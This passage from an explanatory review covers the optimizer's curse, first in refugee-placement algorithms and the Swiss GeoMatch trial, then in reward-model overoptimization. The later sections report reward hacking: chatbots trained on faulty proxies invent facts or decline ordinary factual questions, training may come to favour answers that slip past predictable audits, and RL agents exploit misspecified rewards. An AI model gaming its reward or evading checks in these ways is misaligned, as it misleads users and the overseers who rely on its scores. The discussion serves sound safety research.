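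Few real treatments stop working so suddenly. Bastani and colleagues accept this, but argue that such errors can arise much more easily in problems with many personal characteristics. The training data for a model of refugee employment, for example, may include very few people from a particular country in a particular small town.

More flexible models can fit a peaked curve, but they need regularization, which shrinks uncertain estimates so that the model doesn't fit noise. This shrinkage can also create a false gain. In the researchers' example, each refugee has a score x that averages zero, and the outcome is 10x in either of two cities. Almost everyone in the past went to city B, so there is enough data to estimate the effect of x accurately in B but not in A. A common form of regularization splits the effect, so that the model predicts 10x in B and 5x in A.

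A refugee with a score of −1 will have an outcome of −10 in either city, but the model predicts −5 in A. The optimizer therefore sends everyone with a below-average score to A. If the scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the predicted average gain is 2.0, but the true gain is zero. A model fitted to a second sample would have the same error, because regularization biases the predictions in the same direction each time. Shrinkage removed the optimizer's curse when the prior was right, but here it makes people with poor prospects appear to do better in the city with less data.

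### Predicted gains from better placement

Refugee placement became the main test case for this criticism. *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment* (Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2018) proposed a three-step method. First, a separate model for each location predicts a refugee's chance of finding work there from characteristics such as age, country of origin and language. Next, the method combines these chances for each case, which is usually a family because families move together. The researchers used the chance that at least one member finds work, so a family with two adults who each have a 30% chance gets 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%. Finally, an optimizer assigns cases to locations to maximize the average of these combined chances, without sending any location more cases than it actually received.

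With these limits, the method can't send everyone to the strongest labour market, so it has to find people who do unusually well in particular places. In Switzerland, for example, speaking French helped refugees more in French-speaking cantons (regions) than in German-speaking ones.

Bansak and colleagues fitted their models to data on earlier arrivals and tried the method on later ones. For 919 refugees who arrived in the United States in the third quarter of 2016, it raised predicted employment after 90 days from 34% to 48%. For 888 who arrived in Switzerland in 2013, it raised predicted employment in the third year from 15% to 26%. The researchers predicted outcomes under the new placements with the same models they had used to choose those placements. They wrote that they had not tested the method prospectively and that a randomized trial would be the ideal test.

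Agencies did not wait for one. According to *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement* (2021), the American agency HIAS had been using similar software, called Annie MOORE, since 2017. In a later paper, *Outcome-Driven Dynamic Refugee Assignment with Allocation Balancing* (2020), Bansak and Paulson compared ways to place refugees as they arrive, and also took each refugee's predicted chances of finding work as given. This is a reasonable way to compare assignment rules, but it can't show how many more people would find work.

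### A simulation in which placement cannot help

In February 2026 Bastani and colleagues tested the evaluation method on artificial refugees whose expected total employment no placement could improve. Each refugee's chance of work was the average of a personal part and a location part, with no interaction between them. If two refugees are placed in two cities with one place each, swapping them doesn't change the total, because it still includes both personal parts and both location parts.

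| | Chance of work in city 1 | Chance of work in city 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refugee A | 30% | 20% |
| Refugee B | 50% | 40% |

City 1 is better for both refugees by the same amount, so either assignment produces 0.7 jobs on average. If the model overestimates A's chance of finding a job in city 1 by 6 percentage points, the optimizer sends A there and predicts 0.76 jobs. If the model underestimates that chance by 6 points, the optimizer sends B there and predicts 0.70. The two errors don't cancel, as with the television factory's profit estimates.

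The full simulation had 43 locations, 33,000 refugees for fitting the models and 1,000 to place, with numbers chosen to resemble the American data from 2018. Model-based evaluation gave estimated gains of around 60%, within the range of 22% to 75% reported in published studies of refugee placement. Boosted trees, the type of model used in 2018, had the largest bias in the main comparison, but other versions of the simulation produced larger biases for the other two types of model.

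The researchers also tried refitting the models on resampled versions of the data and averaging the results, as one earlier study had done. For boosted trees, the false gain shrank but remained large. For a simpler regression model, it didn't shrink at all, because each refitted model had much the same faults.

Bastani and colleagues' simulation shows that the method can report a large gain when there is none, though they caution that it doesn't prove the real placements ineffective. The 2018 figures alone therefore could not establish whether those placements worked. How much of the gain predicted for them was false depends on how closely the real models resembled the simulated ones.

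### Weighting the outcomes that people observed

The critics had sent their argument to the original team before publishing it. In May 2026 the team replied with new estimates that rely on observed outcomes, in Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. Their main tool was inverse probability weighting, which uses only the refugees whom the agency happened to send to the location the algorithm would have chosen. If Yᵢ is 1 when refugee i found work and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the chance that the agency would send that refugee to that location, the estimated employment rate is

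(sum of Yᵢ/pᵢ) ÷ (sum of 1/pᵢ),

with both sums taken over these matching refugees.

Suppose the algorithm would send 400 refugees to a city that took 20% of past arrivals, and 100 to a town that took 5%. By chance, about 80 of the 400 and 5 of the 100 actually went to those places. In the estimate, each of the 80 counts as five people, and each of the 5 counts as twenty. The estimate doesn't use a model to predict anyone's outcome, so an optimizer has no prediction errors to exploit. But if one more of the five people in the town had found work, the estimated number of refugees in work would rise by 20.

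The method also assumes that the agency's past placements didn't depend on anything that affects employment but is missing from the data, and that each recommended location had some chance of being chosen. Based on tests and conversations with the agency, the team considers the American placements close to random. The method further assumes that one refugee's placement doesn't affect another's chance of work.

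A variant called augmented weighting starts from the model's prediction and uses the matching refugees to correct it. If their outcomes fall short of the predictions by 5 points, after weighting and averaging across everyone placed, a predicted rate of 48% becomes 43%. If the placement probabilities are right, the corrected figure is right on average even with a poor model, though a good model makes it more precise.

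The table gives the estimated gains in percentage points for four of the team's ten analyses, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. "Pooled" means the algorithm treated all locations with less than 1% of placements as one and chose among them at random.

| Analysis | Model-based | Weighting | Augmented weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
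| Original models, pooled | 12.5 | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) |
| Newer models | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| Newer models, pooled | 7.8 | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) |

If the models had been badly over-optimistic, weighting should usually have given lower figures, but it gave higher ones in six of the ten analyses. This is some evidence that the real models did not behave like the simulated ones. However, the analyses use only two overlapping sets of refugees, so they are not independent, and four of the ten intervals for plain weighting include zero. Bansak and colleagues conclude that selection did not drive their 2018 results. An interval from −0.4 to 28.8 is too wide to establish that, although the evidence as a whole makes a real gain likely.

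They suggest that regularization may explain why their models' predictions were not too optimistic. If people differ in where they do best, a regularized model will detect some of these differences but understate them, so its plan may do better than predicted. In the critics' two-city example, however, regularization made the model predict a difference that didn't exist. An analyst can't tell from the model's average accuracy which effect is larger.

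### The Swiss trial

The randomized trial that the team had called for in 2018 began in January 2020, and the results appeared in September 2026. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Swiss State Secretariat for Migration tested a tool called GeoMatch. For each eligible case, a computer chose at random whether to recommend the canton that GeoMatch had selected to raise employment or a randomly drawn canton. The random draw is roughly how Switzerland normally places refugees who have no special reason to be in a particular canton.

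Placement officers saw the recommended canton, but neither they nor the refugees knew which method had chosen it. Officers followed about 97% of the recommendations. Each group had its own copy of the same quotas for cantons and nationalities, so the two groups didn't compete for places and were spread across the cantons in almost the same way. GeoMatch therefore could not send more people to the strongest labour markets, and any gain had to come from a better match between people and cantons.

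The main analysis covers 2,000 cases with 2,156 adults. It compares the groups by the recommendation each case received, whether or not officers followed it.

| Outcome | Random canton | Gain with GeoMatch, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of months employed over three years, all cases | 22.3% | 2.2 | 0.05 to 4.3 |
| The same, for cases placed in 2022 and 2023 | 22.3% | 3.9 | 1.1 to 6.7 |
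| Adults employed in the 36th month | 44.8% | 4.6 | 0.8 to 8.5 |

The first row shows the main outcome, which the researchers chose in advance, and the gain is only just statistically significant. When they counted each adult separately instead of averaging within cases, the gain was 1.95 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 4.0. The difference between the groups was close to zero in the first months and grew over the three years.

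The results in the other two rows are more tentative because the researchers had not specified those analyses in advance. They registered their plan in March 2023, three years after the trial began but before they received the employment data. They did warn in the plan that the pandemic might weaken predictions based on earlier years, so comparing cohorts was a natural choice. Effects were indistinguishable from zero for refugees placed in 2020 and 2021. The difference between the earlier and later cohorts was statistically significant with the planned adjustments (p = 0.039) but not without them (p = 0.070).

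### Why the gain was smaller than predicted

The 2018 study predicted a gain of 11 percentage points in third-year employment. The most comparable result in the trial was a gain of 4.6 points in the 36th month. The relative gains differ more, at 73% and about 10%, mostly because employment without the algorithm was 15% in the earlier group and 45% in the trial.

The trial gave the optimizer less freedom than the 2018 calculation had. That calculation limited only the number of cases in each canton, so it could send many refugees of one nationality to a canton where they shared a language with the residents or could join others from their country. The trial's nationality quotas largely prevented this. The 2018 calculation also placed a whole year's arrivals at once, whereas in the trial each case had to be placed before anyone knew who would arrive next. GeoMatch therefore had to keep places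 open for later arrivals who might need them more. It could also use only half of the available places, because the comparison group had the rest.

The models were also weaker because they used fewer characteristics, none of which recorded education, work experience or how well a refugee spoke the local language. The first models were also trained on data from before the pandemic, which closed many of the restaurants and hotels where refugees often find their first jobs. The government retrained the models roughly every quarter, but the outcome they predicted took three years to observe, so retraining could not account for the pandemic in time.

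These reasons could explain the whole shortfall, but they don't show that the original 2018 estimate was accurate. The quotas and the pandemic would have lowered the gain even if that estimate had been right, and the trial cannot separate their effect from any overestimate by the original models.

A fairer test of the models compares the trial's results with what the models predicted for the placements that officers made. For refugees placed in 2022 and 2023, the predicted gain in months employed was 3.0 points and the realized gain was 3.9. The prediction was not too high, although the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 6.7 points. For the 2020 and 2021 cohorts, the models also predicted a gain, but the trial found almost none. Weighting old outcomes would not have revealed this problem in advance either, because those outcomes came from an economy without a pandemic.

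### What the trial settles

The trial is good evidence that algorithmic recommendations raised refugee employment in Switzerland, under strict quotas and averaged over a difficult period, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The trial can't confirm the American predictions, which concern jobs held after 90 days in a different system, or show what GeoMatch would achieve with looser quotas. It also didn't measure whether refugees were happier with where they lived. If a whole country used such a tool, refugees with similar skills might compete for the same local jobs, which could reduce the gain in employment.

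The team that ran the trial also built the tool. Bansak and Hainmueller developed the core algorithm, and they and a colleague carried out the statistical analysis. They declare no competing interests and received no payment from the Swiss government for the tool. They had little room to influence the main result, because a computer assigned the cases and the outcomes came from government registers. They had more discretion over the later analyses, including the split by cohort. Other researchers can apply to the Swiss government for the data, and an independent analysis would be valuable.

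*Policies for Refugee Integration* (Hainmueller 2026), a review of 181 publications, cites the trial as evidence that better matching raises employment within existing quotas. Hainmueller helped lead the trial, so the review is not an independent assessment of it. The review also lists major gaps in research on refugee policy as a whole, including whether results transfer to other settings and how well programmes work at scale.

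A government may not need a precise estimate to decide whether to use the tool. The researchers put the running cost at 50 Swiss francs per adult and the public benefit of each extra month of employment at 1,950 francs. The tool then covers its running costs if it adds 0.026 months of work per adult over three years, which raises the employment rate by about 0.07 percentage points. The main estimate is thirty times as large. The calculation leaves out the cost of developing the tool, which matters more for a country with few refugees.

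### Choosing how to measure a plan

Model-based estimates are easy to compute and look precise, so they help in deciding which plans to test properly. But they are weak evidence of how much a plan will deliver, especially when it makes decisions that were rare in the past. Weighting is better when past decisions were close to random and enough of them match the new plan. Bastani and colleagues point out that many problems fall in between. The roughly 30,000 refugees in the American data were enough to fit a model that seemed accurate, but too few for weighting to give a precise estimate with so many locations.

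A trial can also capture things that no calculation from old data includes, such as officers overriding recommendations or changes in the economy. But the Swiss trial took more than six years to produce results, and even with 2,000 cases, the main effect was barely distinguishable from zero. When outcomes take years to appear, it makes sense to use weighting first, if the data allow, and then introduce the plan for a randomly chosen part of the population.

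Planners can also choose a plan whose gain will be easier to verify. In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) select plans for both their expected gain and their expected z-score in a later check that weights held-out data. The z-score is the estimated gain divided by its standard error, and a higher expected z-score makes the check more likely to confirm a real gain.

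Suppose an agency has been assigning people to an old or a new programme by coin toss. The new programme raises the outcome by 10 points for half the people and by 1 point for the rest, and outcomes are equally noisy in both groups. The plan with the highest expected gain puts everyone in the new programme, which improves on the coin toss by an average of 2.75 points. The second group contributes little of this gain but half of the noise in the estimate. The plan with the highest z-score puts everyone in the first group in the new programme, but only 55% of the second group. Its expected gain is 2.53 points, but its z-score is 29% higher. To reach the same z-score with the first plan, the agency would need about two thirds more data.

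These plans stay closer to past practice and leave some decisions to chance. Switzerland already places many refugees at random, though random decisions may be hard to defend in medicine. The method still uses a model to decide where to depart from past practice, so a poor model can lead to a poor plan. The later check doesn't rely on that model, so a poor plan is unlikely to pass it. Bastani and colleagues have so far tested the method only in simulations. Merging small locations, as the refugee team did in some of its estimates, is a simpler way to make a gain easier to verify, but it gives up any benefit from choosing among those locations.

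## Learned scores under optimization: value estimates and reward models

A placement algorithm picks the option with the highest estimated value once for each refugee. Some machine-learning methods do this at every training step and then use that estimate as a training target, so one overestimate can lead to others.

### Q-learning

Q-learning is a method for learning by trial and error. For each situation s and action a, the software stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow. After taking the action, it receives a reward r, finds itself in a new situation s′, and moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards

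r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all next actions a′),

where γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, pointed out that this highest estimate is too high on average when the estimates are noisy, and cited Smith and Winkler's work on the optimizer's curse. Reinforcement-learning researchers usually call the effect maximization bias. For ten actions that are all worth zero, the highest estimate averages 1.54 standard deviations of the error, as it did for ten equally good options.

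The bias can build up because each estimate feeds into others. Suppose a situation always leads back to itself with no reward, and the highest estimate exceeds the typical one by 10 cents. With γ = 0.95, the typical estimate V settles where V = 0.95(V + 0.10), which is $1.90, although the true value is zero.

Van Hasselt's remedy is to keep two sets of estimates, Q_A and Q_B, based on separate experience. When the software updates Q_A, it finds the action with the highest estimate in Q_A but uses Q_B's estimate of that action's value. This is the same as choosing a project with one estimate and reporting another. If ten actions are all worth zero, Q_B's estimate of the chosen action averages zero. When the actions differ in value, the average can be lower than the best action's value. In the earlier example of three options worth −1, 0 and 1, it is 0.32 too low.

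In one of van Hasselt's tests, a roulette player could walk away or choose among 170 bets, which lose about 5 cents per dollar on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates, ordinary Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. A different learning rate reduced these estimates to about $9.60, and Double Q-learning approached the true values much faster. The errors were nearly equal across bets, so they barely affected the bets' ranking, but they made every bet look better than walking away, which is worth $0.

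In a small maze with random rewards, Double Q-learning received much more reward per step than Q-learning, although its estimate of the starting position's value was hardly more accurate.

### Reward models and best-of-n selection

Q-learning at least receives real rewards. Developers of chatbots often have no such signal, because nobody can read and grade every answer during training. They ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict the preferences. The model gives each answer a score, usually fitted so that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B is

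1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Reinforcement learning from human feedback adjusts the chatbot to raise this score. Best-of-n selection leaves the chatbot unchanged, has it generate n answers to each question, and returns the one with the highest score.

If the score were true quality plus noise, the results on the optimizer's curse would apply. Suppose true quality and the noise are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 16 scores is on average 1.77 × √2 = 2.50 above the mean. Half of this is noise, so the chosen answer is on average 1.25 better than the mean. A perfect score would raise this gain to 1.77, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that no way of choosing among the answers can do better than that. The reward model's score therefore overstates the gain by a factor of two, but generating more answers always increases the expected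 quality of the chosen one.

### The rise and fall of true quality

With real reward models, more optimization can eventually make answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid the expense of collecting many human judgements, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which rose at first and later fell.

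To measure how far optimization had moved the chatbot from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y and π(y) is the new probability, then

KL = sum over all answers of π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

The KL divergence between the new model and the starting model is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the new model favours answers that the starting model rarely gave. Gao and colleagues defined the distance d as √KL.

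For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n. Let u be the share of the starting model's answers that score below a given answer. A single answer is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1, but the best of n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this density over the chosen answers gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16, this is 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835, so d = 1.35. The fitted formulas for the gold score, measured from the starting model's average, are

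R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy and the method. The table applies the best-of-n formula with α = 1 and two illustrative values of β.

| Answers per question, n | Distance d | Gold score if β = 0.2 | Gold score if β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
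| 256 | 2.13 | 1.22 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 0.07 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

The score peaks at d = α/(2β), and larger proxies had a smaller β, so developers could optimize against them for longer before reaching the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted only to known results. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

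Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a chatbot directly on people's comparisons, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted those results.

### Why noise alone cannot explain the fall

Gao and colleagues note that independent normal noise would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher after the extra length stops helping. The clinic's analyst made the same mistake by extending a straight line to the full dose.

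This difference determines which remedies can work. Shrinking every score equally would not prevent the fall, because the answers would stay in the same order. Preventing it requires a better proxy, less optimization or new evidence about the answers that optimization now favours.

The gold model is itself a learned score, so the decline in its scores shows only that the proxy departed from the gold model. The experiment doesn't measure any difference between people's labels and what they really want, which would add to the error.

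More data improves the proxy, but with sharply diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached, with n up to 8,192. This peak was roughly proportional to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

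Their theory treats answers as draws from a normal distribution and suggests letting the KL divergence grow in step with log M. The data do not single out this formula for every proxy. For the smallest, it explained 99.2% of the variation, while a formula using log M explained 99.0%.

### Stopping at the peak

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that under best-of-n, average true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. If quality rises and then falls, a developer can look for the peak and stop there. Quality can also fall and then rise, so a decline at small n may reverse with more sampling.

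Even if only a small fraction of answers are bad, choosing the one with the highest proxy score out of n can raise average quality at first and then lower it as n grows. Suppose an answer's true quality equals its rank by proxy score, scaled from 0 to 1, except that the top 5% of answers are worthless. The average quality of the chosen answer is then n/(n + 1) × 0.95ⁿ⁺¹. It rises from 0.45 at n = 1 to 0.62 at n = 4, and falls to 0.39 at n = 16, where the chosen answer is in the worthless top 5% more than half the time.

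Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm finds the peak in true quality from a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. It can also tune a softer rule that usually picks a high-scoring answer but not always the highest. In one test, the proxy matched true quality except in the top 5% of 60,000 answers, where the researchers reversed the relationship. The softer rule gave about 10% higher quality than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

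They also trained proxies on a gold model's comparisons and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 questions. Where true quality rose and then fell, tuning found the peak. When a proxy always conflicted with the gold score, the best policy was to ignore it. The method takes little compute, but someone must first obtain true scores, and the best n may change with the questions people ask.

### Limits on departure from the starting model

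Developers who use reinforcement learning usually reduce the reward by a penalty proportional to the model's KL divergence from the starting model. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. At any given divergence, the gold score was no higher with the penalty than without it, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

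A KL limit can also fail completely if the reward model's errors have heavy tails, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.) KL divergence averages over answers, so a model can make a very rare answer many times more likely while adding little to the divergence.

Suppose a share P(t) of the starting model's answers score above t purely because of errors. A new model behaves identically except that it gives such answers with probability 1/t. Its average score rises by about 1 or more, since one answer in t gains roughly t points. When t is large, the KL divergence is approximately

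(1/t) × log((1/t)/P(t)).

With a light tail, such as P(t) = e⁻ᵗ, high scores are so rare that the logarithm grows almost as fast as t, and the divergence approaches 1. With a heavy tail, such as P(t) = 1/t³, the logarithm is only 2 log t, and the divergence approaches zero.

| Score level t | KL divergence, light tail | KL divergence, heavy tail | Rényi divergence, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 2.4 |
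| 100 | 0.94 | 0.08 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 6.9 |

Making such answers a hundred times as likely would add a hundred times as much to the average score, and because the tail is heavy, the KL divergence would still approach zero as t grows. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true quality has a light tail, a model with a tiny KL divergence from the starting model must have almost the same average quality. The average proxy score can therefore grow without limit while average quality barely changes.

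This proves that such models exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary penalty will more likely let both the score and the divergence grow, and they are more worried about a fixed cap on the divergence. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit, but they doubt that real errors are independent.

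Their measurements suggest that current reward models do not have this weakness. Scores from two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed. The researchers also searched for strings that one of these models, Starling 7B, would score highly. Using the best string in 1% of answers would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. These results rule out only the most extreme kind of failure, because quality can also fall when errors are light-tailed.

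*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains that if the starting model rarely exploits an error and a KL limit keeps the divergence small, exploits will remain rare. In the bottom row of the table, exploits occur in only one answer in a thousand, but that is enough to inflate the average score.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting the Rényi divergence instead of the KL divergence. The version in the table is the logarithm of the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over the new model's answers. KL divergence takes the logarithm of each ratio before averaging, which reduces the effect of very large ratios. Rényi divergence averages the ratios first, so it rises as the exploit becomes more extreme. Zhang and colleagues prove that a Rényi limit bounds the average score for a class of heavy tails somewhat thinner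 than the one in the table. In their experiments, it also kept proxy and gold scores closer together than a KL limit did. However, the bound only prevents runaway inflation of the score and does not make the score a better guide to quality.

Another option is to reset the reference model during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) tests training in stages, where each stage penalizes departure from the latest model instead of the original. In theory, k stages should produce the same model as one stage with a penalty k times weaker. In the experiments, proxy scores were similar, but true scores were significantly higher with the resets. The paper attributes this difference to the path that training takes, which the theory ignores.

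### Two reward models, two kinds of bad answer

An average score also hides what kind of answer a chatbot has started to give. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, an October study, trained small chatbots against proxies of similar size, with 1 to 2 billion parameters. True quality was the average score from two larger reward models. They measured the share of the gain in proxy score that true quality did not match:

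1 − (gain in true score)/(gain in proxy score).

After 600 training steps, this unmatched share was between 41% and 66%, depending on the chatbot and proxy. True quality levelled off but hardly fell, which the researchers attribute to the KL penalty. In one run, the unmatched share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at the end, so nearly all the late gain in score came without a matching gain in true quality.

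Neither of the two proxies used in this training could check facts. One, built on the Qwen language model, gave higher scores to confident details. Chatbots trained against it invented facts about nonexistent things, such as studies, laws and towns, in 97% to 100% of test questions, up from 83% and 95% before training. The other, built on Llama, gave higher scores to answers that looked diligent. Chatbots trained against it left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%, and typically explained how to look up the answer instead.

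Both proxies also failed to penalize chatbots for agreeing with a user's wrong answer. Such agreement did not become more common, because it earned no extra score. An error in a reward model therefore seems to matter most when it rewards a behaviour, just as vinegar entered Dantzig's diet because an incorrect figure made it look like a good choice. Before training, a developer can look for such errors by comparing answers that are about equally good but receive very different scores.

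### Audits, ensembles and length penalties

Wang and colleagues then compared several remedies on one combination of chatbot and proxy. In the audits, some training answers received their true score instead of the proxy score, usually minus a penalty if the proxy had overrated them by more than a set amount. The researchers set the penalty at 1 divided by the audit rate. Two language models from another family judged how often the trained chatbot's answers beat those of the starting model.

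| Remedy | Win rate over the starting model |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Penalty for long answers | 60% |
| Lower of two proxies' scores | 61% |
| Random audits of 2%, fine of 50 | 67% |
| Random audits of 5%, no fine | 68% |
| Random audits of 5%, fine of 20 | 71% |
| Random audits of 20%, fine of 5 | 71% |
| Audits wherever two proxies disagree strongly | 73% |

Frequent audits with small penalties worked better than rare audits with large ones, probably in part because a rare, large penalty lets a few answers dominate a training update. The 2% audits barely improved the answers, but they halved the unmatched share of the gain, from 41% to 20%, so a developer who looked only at the gap between predicted and actual quality would have thought they worked.

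The targeted audits did best, but the researchers had set the threshold to audit 5% of answers, and the rate rose to 8.2% as the chatbot changed. Random audits helped about as much per audit. With targeted audits, a slight excess of answers also fell just below the threshold, so training may have begun to favour answers that escape a predictable check. This is only a hint, because the comparison with random audits was not statistically significant.

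Using the lower of two proxies' scores is an ensemble method that, like robust optimization, prepares for the less favourable estimate. It protects against errors that only one proxy makes. Here neither proxy could verify facts, and answers grew to 728 tokens (word fragments) on average. Earlier studies cited by Aouad and colleagues found that ensembles can reduce overoptimization, but this result shows that a second model may not correct a weakness it shares with the first.

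Training the proxy on more data helped more reliably. In best-of-64 tests across all the chatbots and proxies, the average unmatched share fell from 42% with 5,000 comparisons to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000.

### Fresh evidence

The audits used large reward models, not people, so they can only suggest what human checks would achieve. People make mistakes too, and they cost far more per answer. Another way to use them is to collect new comparisons during training and update the reward model. If reinforcement learning covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new proxy for each, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts a gold score of

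k × R(d/k) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Compared with a single round, this adds βd log k. The prediction assumes that every new proxy is as good as the last and that distances add up across rounds. The predicted loss from ordinary noise remains, because α does not change. According to Wang and colleagues, later experiments found that repeated rounds reduce overoptimization, but by less each time.

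Fresh evidence is also the simplest way to measure how much a system has really improved. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model proposes four versions, and the loop keeps the best one if it beats the current version on a small set of test questions. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of proposals were real improvements, so the loop often had few versions to choose from except those that scored well by luck.

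When the loop reused the same 16 questions throughout, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 separate questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. The size of the set matters because a typical comparison between two versions might have a standard error of 8 points on 16 questions and 2 points on 256.

Shrinkage helped correct the estimates. In one set of runs with 16 questions, the winners' measured advantage over the other versions was 5.0 points too high on average, and shrinkage reduced the error to 0.6 points. But stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not produce better final instructions than keeping whichever version scored higher. Using more questions for selection improved the final result on one task but not on another.

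Hu and Tang recommend scoring the original and final instructions on questions that were not used in the selection. With 64 such questions, the estimated improvement was right on average, but a single estimate was typically off by about 6 points. A team that wants to confirm a 3-point improvement would therefore need many more questions.

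## Where learned systems differ from classical optimizers

Shrinkage and fresh test questions help with language models for the same reasons they help with company projects. This supports the view that specification gaming is ordinary optimization of a faulty model. The robot arm that flipped the block and the diet full of vinegar have the same explanation. Neither requires intention, and the same checks should catch both.

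On the learned-habit view, the main difference is that a solver returns a plan, while training returns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in any situation. Training strengthens tendencies that earned reward, and these can appear in situations that training never included. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how a local exploit can become "portable proxy optimization". On this view, someone could fix every error in the objective and still have a system that misbehaves, because people deploy the policy, not the objective.

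If gaming comes only from a wrong model, examining the problem as posed is enough, but if training also creates habits, the system needs to be examined as well.

### Classifying the errors

If the wrong-model view is right, one set of categories should cover both classical optimizers and learned systems. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts faulty rewards into three types. A reward with wrong weights includes the right considerations in the wrong proportions. A reward with a wrong concept uses a poor measure of what people want, such as average speed to measure congestion. A reward with the wrong scope covers too small a domain, such as highways but not local streets.

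| Classical case | Closest type | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing a missed flight connection too low | Wrong weight | Good |
| Dry weight as a measure of fullness | Wrong concept | Good |
| Drag at a single lift coefficient | Wrong scope | Good |
| Crew schedules that assume punctual flights | Wrong scope | Good, since the model covers only days without delays |
| No cost for unstable shifts at Gap | Wrong weight or wrong concept | Unclear, since a missing cost is also a weight of zero |
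| False figures for vinegar's water or an Astro's profit | Wrong weight | Poor, since a fact is wrong and not its importance |
| No limit on salt or labour | None | The error is in the constraints |
| Checkerboards and the nearly free depot | None | The error is in the calculation |
| The best forecast among forty equal designs | None | Every estimate is right on average |

The types fit badly when the fault lies outside the objective. In one of their own experiments, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for keeping a plane alive in a video game while shooting as little as possible. Some agents triggered a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued. This is much closer to exploiting a numerical checker than to any of the three types. The taxonomy doesn't cover this case, but the case is consistent with the wrong-model view, which allows for errors anywhere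 in the model.

Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty rewards in four simulated tasks, using neural networks of different sizes. True performance fell as the networks grew in five of the nine cases: one of the four with wrong weights, three of the four with a wrong concept, and the only one with a wrong scope. Nine cases are too few to show which type of fault is most dangerous.

In four cases, performance on the true goal fell suddenly. One task was to control cars joining a highway, where the true goal was short journeys but the reward was average speed. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and everyone slows to 50 km/h, the average speed is 50. If it stops on the ramp and the others continue at 60, the average across all 20 cars is 57, but the stopped car never finishes its journey. Small networks had the car merge, while larger ones stopped it on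 the ramp.

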